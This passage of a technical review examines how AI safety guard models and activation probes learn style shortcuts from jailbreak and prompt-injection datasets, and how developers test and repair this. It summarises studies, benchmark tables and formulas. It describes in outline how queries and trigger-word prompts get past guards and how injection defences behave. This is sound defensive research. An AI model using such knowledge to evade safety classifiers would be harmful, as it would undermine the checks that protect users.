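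The best evidence for this practice is still the WildJailbreak experiment, in which the chatbot almost stopped refusing wrapped benign prompts once its training data included some. Other developers have adopted a simple version. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, uses model-written harmless prompts in the form of a role followed by a task. The instruction given to the model contains a single example, in which an admissions officer under threat asks how to identify applicants' race. One example is likely to produce many similar prompts, and this one is hard to call harmless. Better examples would put plainly innocent tasks inside the scenes from the harmful class.

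### Translating both classes

A prompt's language can also become a style confound. In early tests, HaloGuard's developers found that their guard missed many more harmful prompts in translation than in English, so they added translated harmful prompts to the training data, but no translated benign ones. The guard then treated any non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

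A test set with the same imbalance would hide this failure. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a test set whose harmful half includes Bengali prompts from MultiJail, a multilingual jailbreak collection. All of its benign prompts come from AlpacaEval, a general set of instructions, and none of the listed benign sources is in Bengali. Blocking every Bengali prompt would therefore add no false positives on this test.

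HaloGuard's developers corrected the problem in their 46-language dataset by translating each harmful prompt together with its benign twin. They also had to stop the translator from tidying up the prose, since language models tend to turn slang and fragments into polite, complete sentences. If most of the benign prompts had been casual, for example, translation would have changed them more than the harmful ones.

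In this method, the translator produces two labelled lines. The first, headed REGISTER, describes the source's register, tone and voice. The second, headed TRANSLATION, gives the translation in that same register. The instructions forbid the translator to formalise, complete or improve the text, and they specify the script, level of politeness and use of loanwords for each language. A low sampling temperature of 0.2 discourages creative rewriting. Reviewers can check the translation against the REGISTER line, but naming a register doesn't guarantee that the translation keeps it, and the report doesn't measure how often it did.

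Translation also brings back the filtering problem. A model may refuse to translate a harmful prompt, and one refusal in Swahili got past a detector that looked for English phrases. The developers now compare each translation's embedding with those of 16 standard refusals and discard close matches. Refusals remove 5% to 20% of the harmful translations in most languages, while benign prompts give a translator little reason to refuse. A second check, applied only to harmful prompts, looks for translations that soften the intent. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the developers turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

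*HaloGuard 1.0* says harmful and safe prompts are roughly balanced in each language, but its own figures show they aren't. The error rates below are for its smaller guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

| Language group | Harmful share of the data | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
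| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| African | 36.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

Language still predicts the label, but in the opposite direction, since prompts in every other group are now less likely to be harmful than those in English. The guard's errors don't follow that pattern, because it flags about two-thirds of benign prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups. The developers call their correction "only partial" and attribute this to a shortage of harmful examples in those two groups. That explanation doesn't fit the table, where three other groups have even smaller harmful shares and far fewer false alarms. Such a shortage would also be more likely to make a guard too lenient than too strict.

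For some scripts, the correction may have worked better than the developers suggest. They compare each group with an English false-positive rate of 4.3%, but that figure comes from a different set of benchmarks. The English rate in the same table is 22.1%, and the rates for the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group and the Arabic-script group are close to it. The guard therefore no longer seems to treat every unfamiliar script as a sign of harm.

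The table probably covers fewer languages than its group names suggest. Its overall averages match those for PolyGuardPrompts, a translated benchmark in 17 languages, when each group is weighted by its number of languages in that benchmark. Hindi is the benchmark's only Indic language and Thai its only Southeast Asian one, so the two worst results may each describe a single language. The report presents the table as a separate internal evaluation and describes the shared average F1 of 86.1 as reassuring, but this agreement adds no evidence if both results come from the same test.

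### What HaloGuard's benchmark results show

HaloGuard combines all of these practices except personas. Across seven English-language safety benchmarks, the small guard averaged an F1 of 90.9 and the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 92.1. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of the other open guards in the comparison, averaged 87.0 with 7 billion parameters. The small guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of benign prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

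But the report contains no ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) for these practices or for the matched pairs, so the scores can't be credited to any one of them. Some of the gain could come from the narrow policy categories or simply from having 1.2 million training prompts.

The anchors further complicate the comparison because they include prompts from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks. HaloGuard therefore learned from text in the style of those benchmarks, although its developers excluded the test prompts themselves. Its small version has its largest leads on two of the four, ToxicChat (83.5 against 75.6 for the best rival) and WildGuard's test set (95.9 against 88.9). Familiar style can't fully explain these results, since the small version trails on a third, Aegis (86.7 against 91.4), and leads on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which isn't among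 the listed anchor sources.

Astroware, which makes HaloGuard, is also reporting on its own product, and its figures don't always agree. The report gives the larger guard's false-positive rate as 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another. *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, Astroware's model card for that version, notes the discrepancy but doesn't resolve it. The card also gives two different average multilingual false-positive rates, 19.2% in a table and 1.6% in the paragraph below it.

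The developers also publish a corrected F1 of 95.3 for the small guard. To get it, they reviewed 1,420 prompts that their guards had got wrong and judged them by their own policy. They decided that the benchmark's label was wrong for 77% of the prompts labelled harmful that the guards had missed, but for only 3% of the false alarms. Some of the labels they list do look wrong, such as the harmful label on "Tell me a joke about men". But they reviewed only the guards' failures, so where a guard had matched a wrong label, its answer still counted as correct.

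The translation failure is the closest the report comes to testing a single practice. It shows that translating only harmful prompts can teach a guard model to treat a writing system as a sign of harm. But the developers give one example sentence and no error rate for the earlier version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

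## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on style

A developer can test whether a trained classifier relies on style by rewording prompts without changing what they ask for, or by changing the request while keeping the style, and checking whether the classifier's decisions change. Another option is to test the classifier on a dataset from an unfamiliar source, where the style cues from training may no longer match the labels. Researchers have tried both approaches and found that some classifiers depend heavily on wording and format, but most of the experiments changed something else along with the style.

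### Probes that failed on unfamiliar datasets

Wang and colleagues tested probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each probe, they combined up to 500 harmful prompts from one dataset with up to 500 benign prompts from another, and held out a fifth of the prompts for testing. The probe read the model's activations at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on the held-out prompts, which came from the same two datasets.

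The researchers then trained probes on benign prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested the probes on other datasets. The probes detected between 0.4% and 43.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and at most 30.5% of those in HarmBench, but correctly classified 79% to 95% of the benign prompts in Dolly.

Part of this drop could come from the threshold above which a probe flags a prompt. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, because the probes scored OR-Bench's prompts lower.

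A badly placed threshold can't explain the worst results, though. One Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts, 1.2% of AdvBench's harmful ones and none of HarmBench's. Probes on three other models with the same training data also flagged more of Dolly than of either harmful benchmark. A probe that had learned nothing useful would flag all three datasets at about the same rate, so these probes had learned something that made them flag these harmless prompts more often than the harmful ones.

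Sentence form is a plausible cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that associated questions with harm would therefore classify most of AdvBench as harmless. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they ran three studies of what the probes had learned.

### Harmless content in the form of a harmful prompt

The first study compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from the words or short word sequences in a prompt. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and mostly above 95%. Wording alone was therefore enough to separate the classes, but a probe that detected harm perfectly would also score close to 100% on such easy data.

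In the second, more informative study, researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the prompt's grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The researchers trained probes on the original harmful prompts and a benign dataset, then tested them on the altered prompts, which a good probe should classify as harmless.

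In the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the altered prompts. The paraphrases still asked for something harmless but no longer followed the sentence patterns of the harmful dataset.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, harmless content in the same form | Accuracy, harmless content paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
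| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The Gemma probe classified only 24.4% of the harmless prompts correctly and flagged the other 75.6%. Removing the harmful content from AdvBench's prompts lowered the share it flagged by only about 23 percentage points, from roughly 99%. Paraphrasing the harmless prompts lowered it by another 58 points, to 17.3%, so for this probe the form of a prompt mattered more than twice as much as its content.

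Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacement words that sound or look like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". The altered prompts can be strange, and they keep traces of the harmful vocabulary. The researchers don't report having people check that every altered prompt was harmless. They also don't say whether the originals of the test prompts were in the training data. If they were, a probe could have flagged an altered prompt just because it closely resembled a prompt it was trained on.

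### Did paraphrasing remove one style or add another?

Wang and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing helped because it removed the harmful dataset's instructional patterns. But GPT-4o's paraphrases may have passed as benign because they resembled the benign training prompts, which came from Alpaca. Alpaca was also written by an OpenAI model.

A third possibility is that the probes did not flag the paraphrases because they were unfamiliar, without detecting anything benign in them. In the earlier experiment, the probes did not flag most prompts from unfamiliar datasets, even harmful ones.

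One missing test would help to choose between these explanations. The results for the Gemma probe on AdvBench fill three of the four cells below:

| | Original form | GPT-4o paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content** | About 99% flagged | Not tested |
| **Harmless content** | 75.6% flagged | 17.3% flagged |

If the probe still flagged nearly all the harmful prompts after GPT-4o had paraphrased them, it could detect harmful content without the familiar form. If it flagged only about 17%, its decisions would depend almost entirely on form. The second result would fit both the Alpaca explanation and the idea that probes fail to flag anything unfamiliar. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could repeat the test with Dolly as the benign training set, because people wrote Dolly's prompts.

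The second study did use Dolly, and the Gemma probe was then 27.5% accurate on the altered AdvBench prompts, close to the 24.4% with Alpaca. The tendency to flag harmless prompts in a harmful form therefore doesn't depend on a model-written benign class. However, the paraphrase results appear to come only from probes trained with Alpaca. If the rival explanation is right, the paraphrasing may have changed a different cue, but the probe would still be relying on style.

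The third study also included XSTest's safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them. These errors mainly reflect vocabulary, showing that the probes responded to alarming words as well as to sentence patterns.

Better training data can help with such words. *Linear Probes Transfer* describes probes trained on XSTest itself, where alarming words appear under both labels. Each test held out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterparts. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, the probes scored only 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. They flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Much of what they learned from XSTest's pairs didn't carry over to prompts that someone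 else had written by a different method.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested for the same weakness on a larger scale, using a benchmark that combines 18 public datasets and contains about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or the output of software tools. The benign data includes ordinary chatbot requests and emails from the Enron corpus.

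Fomin merged one small dataset with a similar one, leaving 17, and ran a leave-one-dataset-out test. This means training a probe on 16 datasets, testing it on the one left out, and repeating until every dataset has been the test set. In ordinary cross-validation, by contrast, each test fold contains prompts from the same datasets as the training folds.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points, before rounding |
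|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The official test splits that came with six of the datasets didn't reveal the gap either, since the Llama probe scored 0.997 on them.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The Llama probe's accuracy on one prompt-injection dataset was 69.1% when Fomin left that dataset out of training, compared with 94.5% on its official test split when it was included. For another dataset, the difference was only 1.2 points. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks hidden in tool output without having trained on that dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

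Some of the gap may come from the way Fomin calculated the AUROC. The leave-one-dataset-out figures pool scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC will fall even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. Differences in scale can't explain the low accuracy on individual datasets, although a poor threshold could explain some of it.

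### How much of a probe's weight depends on one dataset

A probe can exploit differences between datasets only if those differences are present in the activations. Fomin tested this by training a classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was 96.6% accurate, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class, identifying the dataset often reveals the label.

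The 96.6% figure comes from a classifier that used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning, such as "role-play" or "email formatting". Accuracy on the raw activations was 89.1%.

To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin introduced a measure called coefficient retention. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is

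r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. When datasets are left out one at a time, the weight changes only slightly for most of them but drops to 0.3 for one. Retention is based on the worst case, so it is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 for this feature. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset was responsible for the weight. A negative retention means that leaving out one dataset made the feature indicate the opposite label.

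Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe were shortcuts, compared with 44% for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama, it was 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

The measure can reveal shortcuts that a simple count would not. Six of the 14 Llama features were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in benign ones, which would normally make them look useful. But one of the six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single prompt-injection dataset.

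But low retention doesn't prove that a feature represents style. In this benchmark, nearly all the attempts to extract a password come from one dataset. A feature that detected requests for a password would be a legitimate sign of an attack, but it would probably lose most of its weight without that dataset. Retention can't distinguish this feature from one that detects the dataset's formatting.

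### Whether style explains the gap

Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 features changed the average AUROC on the mixed-class datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. This result doesn't rule out style either, because several features could represent the same habit of phrasing.

The gap also appeared on five datasets with a real mixture of harmful and benign prompts, where accuracy was 12.5 points lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test than in cross-validation. Recognising one of these datasets doesn't reveal a prompt's label, so the drop must have another cause. The probes may have relied on style differences between the harmful and benign prompts within a dataset, or they may have lacked training examples of the held-out dataset's topics and attacks.

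The protocol can't separate those possibilities, because leaving out a dataset removes its style, topics and attack methods together. Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. With both AdvBench and HarmBench missing from the training data, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on each had evidently helped the probe detect the other, but the two datasets share both a type of attack and blunt phrasing. The type of attack isn't the whole explanation, though, because when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench.

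A follow-up study, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), suggests that the training data is only part of the problem. David and Fomin ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks and ranked each set of attacks against the same pool of benign prompts. They added a short instruction after each prompt, asking the model to classify the input, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. With the Llama model, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points and the score on HarmBench from 80.9 to 91.1 out of 100.

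The gain was almost as large (3.6 points) when the instruction called the classes "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign". An instruction of similar length that only asked the model to read carefully didn't help. The source datasets didn't change, so some of the original failure came from how the probe read the model. David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

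*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* concludes that unfamiliar data remains difficult for both probes and classifiers based on language models.

### Refusing safe prompts because of position or trigger words

Chatbots can also learn shortcuts when developers train them to resist attacks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a chatbot to ignore injected instructions. These instructions often come late in the training prompts, so the researchers asked whether the chatbots had learned to ignore anything in that position.

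They gave each chatbot two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and asked it to answer both. These are the results for questions from MMLU:

| Chatbot | Defence | No answer to the first question | No answer to the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

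The Llama results are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem, because the second question in those prompts was in a separate field labelled "input". StruQ trains chatbots to give less authority to text in a data field, so ignoring a question there is close to the intended behaviour. This objection doesn't apply to Mistral, because both of its questions were in the same user message.

The researchers also counted any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal, so some of these refusals may be incomplete responses. A longer test, with five questions in each prompt, further supports the effect of position. The original Mistral model answered steadily throughout, while the StruQ version answered far fewer questions from the second onwards.

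Li and colleagues then tested separate guard models on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, rejected 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary safe prompts. For ProtectAI's guard, the rates were 53.9% and 13.8%. But the two sets contained entirely different prompts, so differences in topic and phrasing could have contributed to the gaps.

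A second comparison controlled for this by removing the trigger words from the same 113 prompts. Lakera Guard's rejection rate fell by about 11 points, to 47.7%, so the words accounted for a small part of the original 49-point difference. ProtectAI's rate fell by 30 points, to 23.8%, which was most of its 40-point difference. Lakera Guard had looked more sensitive to trigger words in the first comparison, but the second suggests that ProtectAI is.

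### Human-written and synthetic queries about self-harm

A developer might test whether a guard has adapted to machine-written prompts by comparing its results on human-written and synthetic ones. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is about a new way to generate test queries, but its published figures allow this comparison. The researchers gave three unnamed guard models three sets of queries about self-harm. The table shows the percentage that each guard classified as safe.

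| Guard | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.6% | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| B | 13.7% | 11.3% | 56.4% |
| C | 40.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% |

Guard C caught 98% of the generic synthetic queries but only about 60% of the human-written ones, which is consistent with it having learned the style of synthetic red-team prompts. The other two guards caught the two sets at much more similar rates. The NodeSyn queries were also synthetic but got past all three guards most often, so machine writing by itself didn't make a query easy to catch.

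The sets also differ in much more than style. The human-written queries come from research on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, so many are probably posts by people in distress. A model wrote the generic set after being told to act as a red-team tester and given a definition that names specific kinds of self-harm. The NodeSyn queries combine detailed topics with user groups such as researchers and healthcare professionals.

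Guard C's rule prohibited content that harms oneself or others, and its examples included instructions for suicide. A post about feeling suicidal may contain no request for instructions, so passing it could be consistent with the rule. A clinician's question about self-harm may also deserve an answer. Reviewers checked that the queries were about self-harm, but that doesn't establish that a guard should block them. The test also had no benign queries in each style for comparison. The figures would be better evidence about style if the researchers had rewritten each set's queries in the other sets' styles.

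### A test that changes one thing at a time

A developer can avoid most of these problems by taking labelled prompts that are independent of the training data and rewriting each one in several styles. The styles to try first are those that predicted the label in the audit before training. The test should also include a style that was equally common in both classes, as a control.

The same person or model should rewrite both the harmful and benign prompts. Reviewers should then label each version without seeing the others, and the developer should discard every version of a prompt if any rewrite changes its label. One extra version should reword the prompt without changing its style, to measure the effect of rewriting alone.

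| What to change | What to hold fixed | Result that points to style |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence form, length, tone or format, one at a time | Intent, topic and important terms | The classifier flags more prompts of both classes in the style linked to harm |
| Wording only, as a control | Intent, topic and style | The effect is much smaller than when the style changes |
| Harmful content, replaced with harmless content | Style and, as far as possible, topic | The classifier still flags many of the harmless versions |
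| The style of a left-out dataset, rewritten to match the training data | Intent, topic, attack method and labels | The classifier's score on that dataset recovers |

Suppose a classifier's training data contained mostly harmful commands and benign questions. The developer tests it on prompts written in both forms and gets these invented results:

| | Flagged as commands | Flagged as questions |
|---|---|---|
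| **Harmful prompts** | 92% | 70% |
| **Benign prompts** | 24% | 6% |

Turning a question into a command raises the flag rate by 22 points for harmful prompts and 18 for benign ones, an average style effect of 20 points. The difference in flag rate between harmful and benign prompts is 68 points for commands and 64 for questions, an average intent effect of 66 points, so this classifier responds mainly to intent. A classifier that used only sentence form would have a style effect of 100 points and an intent effect of zero.

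The developer should also check that the style effect is larger than chance. Let b be the number of prompts that the classifier flags only as commands, and c the number it flags only as questions. If the form made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

would usually be between −2 and 2. If the classifier flags 60 of 500 benign prompts only as commands and 20 only as questions, z is 40 / √80, or about 4.5. This formula uses only the prompts on which the decision changed, so it is more sensitive than comparing two unrelated sets of prompts.

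The test needs both harmful and benign prompts. With only benign prompts, a lower flag rate after rewriting could mean either that the classifier ignored a misleading style cue or that it passes anything unfamiliar. If it also misses many more harmful prompts after the same rewriting, the second explanation is more likely. AUROC should accompany the flag rates, since a new style can shift all the scores without affecting how well the classifier ranks harmful prompts above benign ones.

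The last test applies the same idea to Fomin's protocol. The developer rewrites both classes of the left-out dataset in the styles of the training data, without retraining the classifier. If the score recovers by more than ordinary rewording would raise it, that would mean unfamiliar style had caused part of the gap. If the score stays low, the developer should check whether the training data lacks the left-out dataset's topics or attack methods, and whether both sets of labels use the same definition of harm.

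## Repairing a dataset that already has the confound

When these tests show that a classifier relies on style, generating a new dataset is the most thorough remedy but usually the most expensive. A developer can instead correct the trained classifier, change how much each prompt counts in training, or delete, reword or add prompts. How well these repairs work depends largely on whether the dataset already contains exceptions to the misleading pattern, such as harmful questions in a dataset where most questions are benign.

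### Subtracting the effect of words tied to a label

Tasawong and colleagues tried a repair that needs no retraining. They first measured how much guards relied on the 100 words most strongly associated with each label. A random string of words associated with the harmful label contains no request, so a guard should pass it. But WildGuard and NemoGuard, another open guard, generally rejected these strings more often as they got longer, and more often than strings of random vocabulary.

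Adding safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts had the opposite effect. Judging by the guards' recall on that benchmark, WildGuard would have missed about 5 of the original prompts and NemoGuard about 40. With the added words, WildGuard missed up to 20 and NemoGuard up to 135. These tests show that the words can change a guard's verdict, but not how often they do in practice, because few users would send such strings.

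To correct WildGuard, the researchers shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. They then subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score:

corrected score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

Here f is the guard's raw score, λ is a weight based on the share of label-associated words in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. The results are averages over six benchmarks.

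| Words corrected for | α | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Harmful-associated | 0.6 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 80.8 |
| Harmful-associated | 1.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Safe-associated | 1.0 | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

The correction's best setting raised F1 by only 1.2 points. A higher threshold for flagging prompts would also trade recall for precision, and the researchers don't report whether their correction does better. Shuffling keeps words that are real evidence of harm, so the correction subtracts some of that evidence. Tasawong and colleagues call the correction insufficient and recommend fixing the problem during training.

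The corrected scores for each benchmark aren't reported, so it isn't clear whether the repair helped more on unfamiliar data. Before the correction, WildGuard's F1 was 88.7 on its own test set, 70.5 on ToxicChat and 56.9 on OR-Bench. But word associations can't explain all of its behaviour. In XSTest, safe-associated words make up 36.2% of the average harmful prompt, a larger share than in the safe prompts, yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of the harmful ones.

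### Giving rare combinations more weight

Reweighting changes how much each prompt contributes to training. Take the invented dataset from the start, with 900 commands and 100 questions in the harmful class and the reverse in the benign class. To make style and label independent, a developer can give each prompt the weight

w = P(style) · P(label) / P(style and label).

The rare combinations, harmful questions and benign commands, each make up 5% of the data, so their prompts get a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 5. The common ones get 0.56. All four groups then have equal total weight, so the first-word rule is right only half the time. But the 200 rare prompts now carry half the total weight, which reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², from 2,000 to about 720.

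The developer has to balance the groups defined by style and label together. Balancing the classes alone would do nothing here, because each class already has 1,000 prompts. *UNMASK* balances these groups without human annotators by using its pattern-detecting code to sort the examples into them.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares three ways of balancing classes, which also apply to these groups: discarding examples from the larger groups, repeating examples from the smaller ones, or giving the smaller groups more weight. Discarding may be the better choice for a large model, even though it would leave only 400 of the 2,000 prompts, because a large model can memorise 100 heavily weighted exceptions and keep using the shortcut everywhere else. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from mixed sources, cites experiments in which discarding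 examples from the larger groups worked for large models and giving the smaller groups more weight failed.

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports encouraging results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic identities can mislead a toxicity classifier. With ordinary training, the classifier was 92% accurate overall but only 57% accurate on the worst group. Four methods that reweight or rebalance the data raised accuracy on the worst group to 69% or 70%, but lowered overall accuracy to between 87% and 91%. These methods could work because CivilComments contains some comments that break the link between identity mentions and toxicity. A dataset with no harmful questions at all would have no such exceptions to reweight.

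### Fomin's seven attempts

Fomin tried seven fixes on probes and measured each with the leave-one-dataset-out test. The first six used Llama and the last used Gemma.

| Fix | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Remove 16 dataset-identifying directions from the activations | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 ÷ the size of their dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 ÷ the square root of that size | −0.5 |
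| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the classes | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Adversarial training against dataset identity | +0.4 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to eliminating the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The reweighting results are unsurprising, because most of these datasets lack one of the classes and reweighting can't supply it. For example, counting a harmless Enron email ten times doesn't add a malicious one. Weighting by size also gives the 546 prompts in one small dataset as much influence as the 15,000 in the largest.

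Removing directions is a more ambitious fix. From a linear classifier that identifies each prompt's dataset, Fomin extracted the 16 directions in activation space that it used most. If these are perpendicular unit vectors u₁ to u₁₆, an activation h becomes

h′ = h − Σ (uₖ · h) uₖ.

The result has no component left along any of the 16 directions. AdvBench is entirely harmful and Dolly is entirely benign, so a classifier that has to distinguish them can use harm as well as formatting. Some of the "dataset" directions will therefore also carry information about harm, and removing them removes that information too.

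Fomin's measurements fit this explanation. The 16 directions contained 9.2% of the harm probe's weight, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of attacks hidden in emails and lowered it by 34.4 points on one of attacks hidden in tool output, while removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average.

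Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to recognise an unwanted trait may use features of the main task, even when the trait has features of its own that predict it perfectly. It does so because the main-task features let it separate the examples by a wider margin. Removing the features it uses then damages performance on the main task. In their experiments, stronger correlations between the trait and the main task's label led to more damage, until the main classifier was guessing at random.

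A newer method, SPLICE, is designed to remove the unwanted trait while preserving the evidence for the label, which requires that the two don't share a direction. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after other methods that remove the same directions. SPLICE's extra protection therefore wouldn't improve such a classifier.

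### Training against dataset identity

Adversarial training is meant to remove information about a prompt's source dataset while the harm classifier learns. One classifier predicts harm from a shared representation of the prompt, and another predicts the source dataset from the same representation. The developer trains the representation so that the harm predictions improve and the dataset predictions get worse. In Fomin's test, accuracy rose by 13 points on one dataset and fell by 9 on another, and no setting both improved the average and gave stable results across runs.

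Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this approach has a limit when datasets contain different shares of each label. A simpler version of the argument goes as follows. If two datasets look identical in the new representation, any classifier must flag the same share q of both. When their harmful shares are p₁ and p₂, it mislabels at least |p₁ − q| of the first and |p₂ − q| of the second, so the two error rates satisfy

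error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

If Fomin's training had made the datasets identical, the error rates on two of them, one 90.5% malicious and the other 30.3%, would have added up to at least 60 percentage points. For AdvBench and Dolly, the total would have been 100. The training evidently stopped well short of making the datasets identical.

Removal has worked better where researchers could isolate the shortcut. Feng and colleagues selected cases in which refusal wording alone changed a guard's verdict, then used them to find and switch off a small set of internal components. On WildGuard's test set, this cut errors caused by refusal wording by about 79% on average across seven guards and hardly changed their F1. The harmful content stayed the same in each comparison, so the method was less likely to confuse that content with the shortcut. Developers can rarely compare whole datasets this cleanly.

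### Deleting prompts that are easy to guess

Another approach is to delete examples where the shortcut gives the right label. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied AFLite, an algorithm that does this without anyone having to identify the shortcut in advance. It trains simple linear classifiers on many random subsets of the data and records how often they label each held-out example correctly. It then deletes the most predictable examples and repeats the process.

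On SNLI, AFLite cut 550,000 examples to 182,000. A model trained on the remainder did better on HANS, a test in which shallow cues such as shared words give the wrong answer. Its accuracy on one of the three kinds of cue rose from 28.2% to 46.3%, while training on a random subset of the same size gave 19.6%. A stricter filter left 92,000 examples and lowered a strong model's accuracy on the filtered benchmark from 92.6% to 62.6%. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

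That drawback is serious for a safety dataset, because a guard must still learn to block requests that are easy to classify, such as a blunt request for bomb-making instructions. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that such filters can systematically remove whole skills that the filtering model already handles well.

The benefit may not carry over either. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, used AFLite to filter a set of labelled tweets down to a third of its size. The correlation between swear words and the toxic label fell from 0.67 to 0.60. But the model trained on the filtered tweets wrongly flagged 68% of the harmless tweets that contained such words, up from 65% without filtering. Training the model to rely less on the listed words lowered that rate to about 44%, but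 also lowered overall accuracy by about four points.

### Rewording both classes with one model

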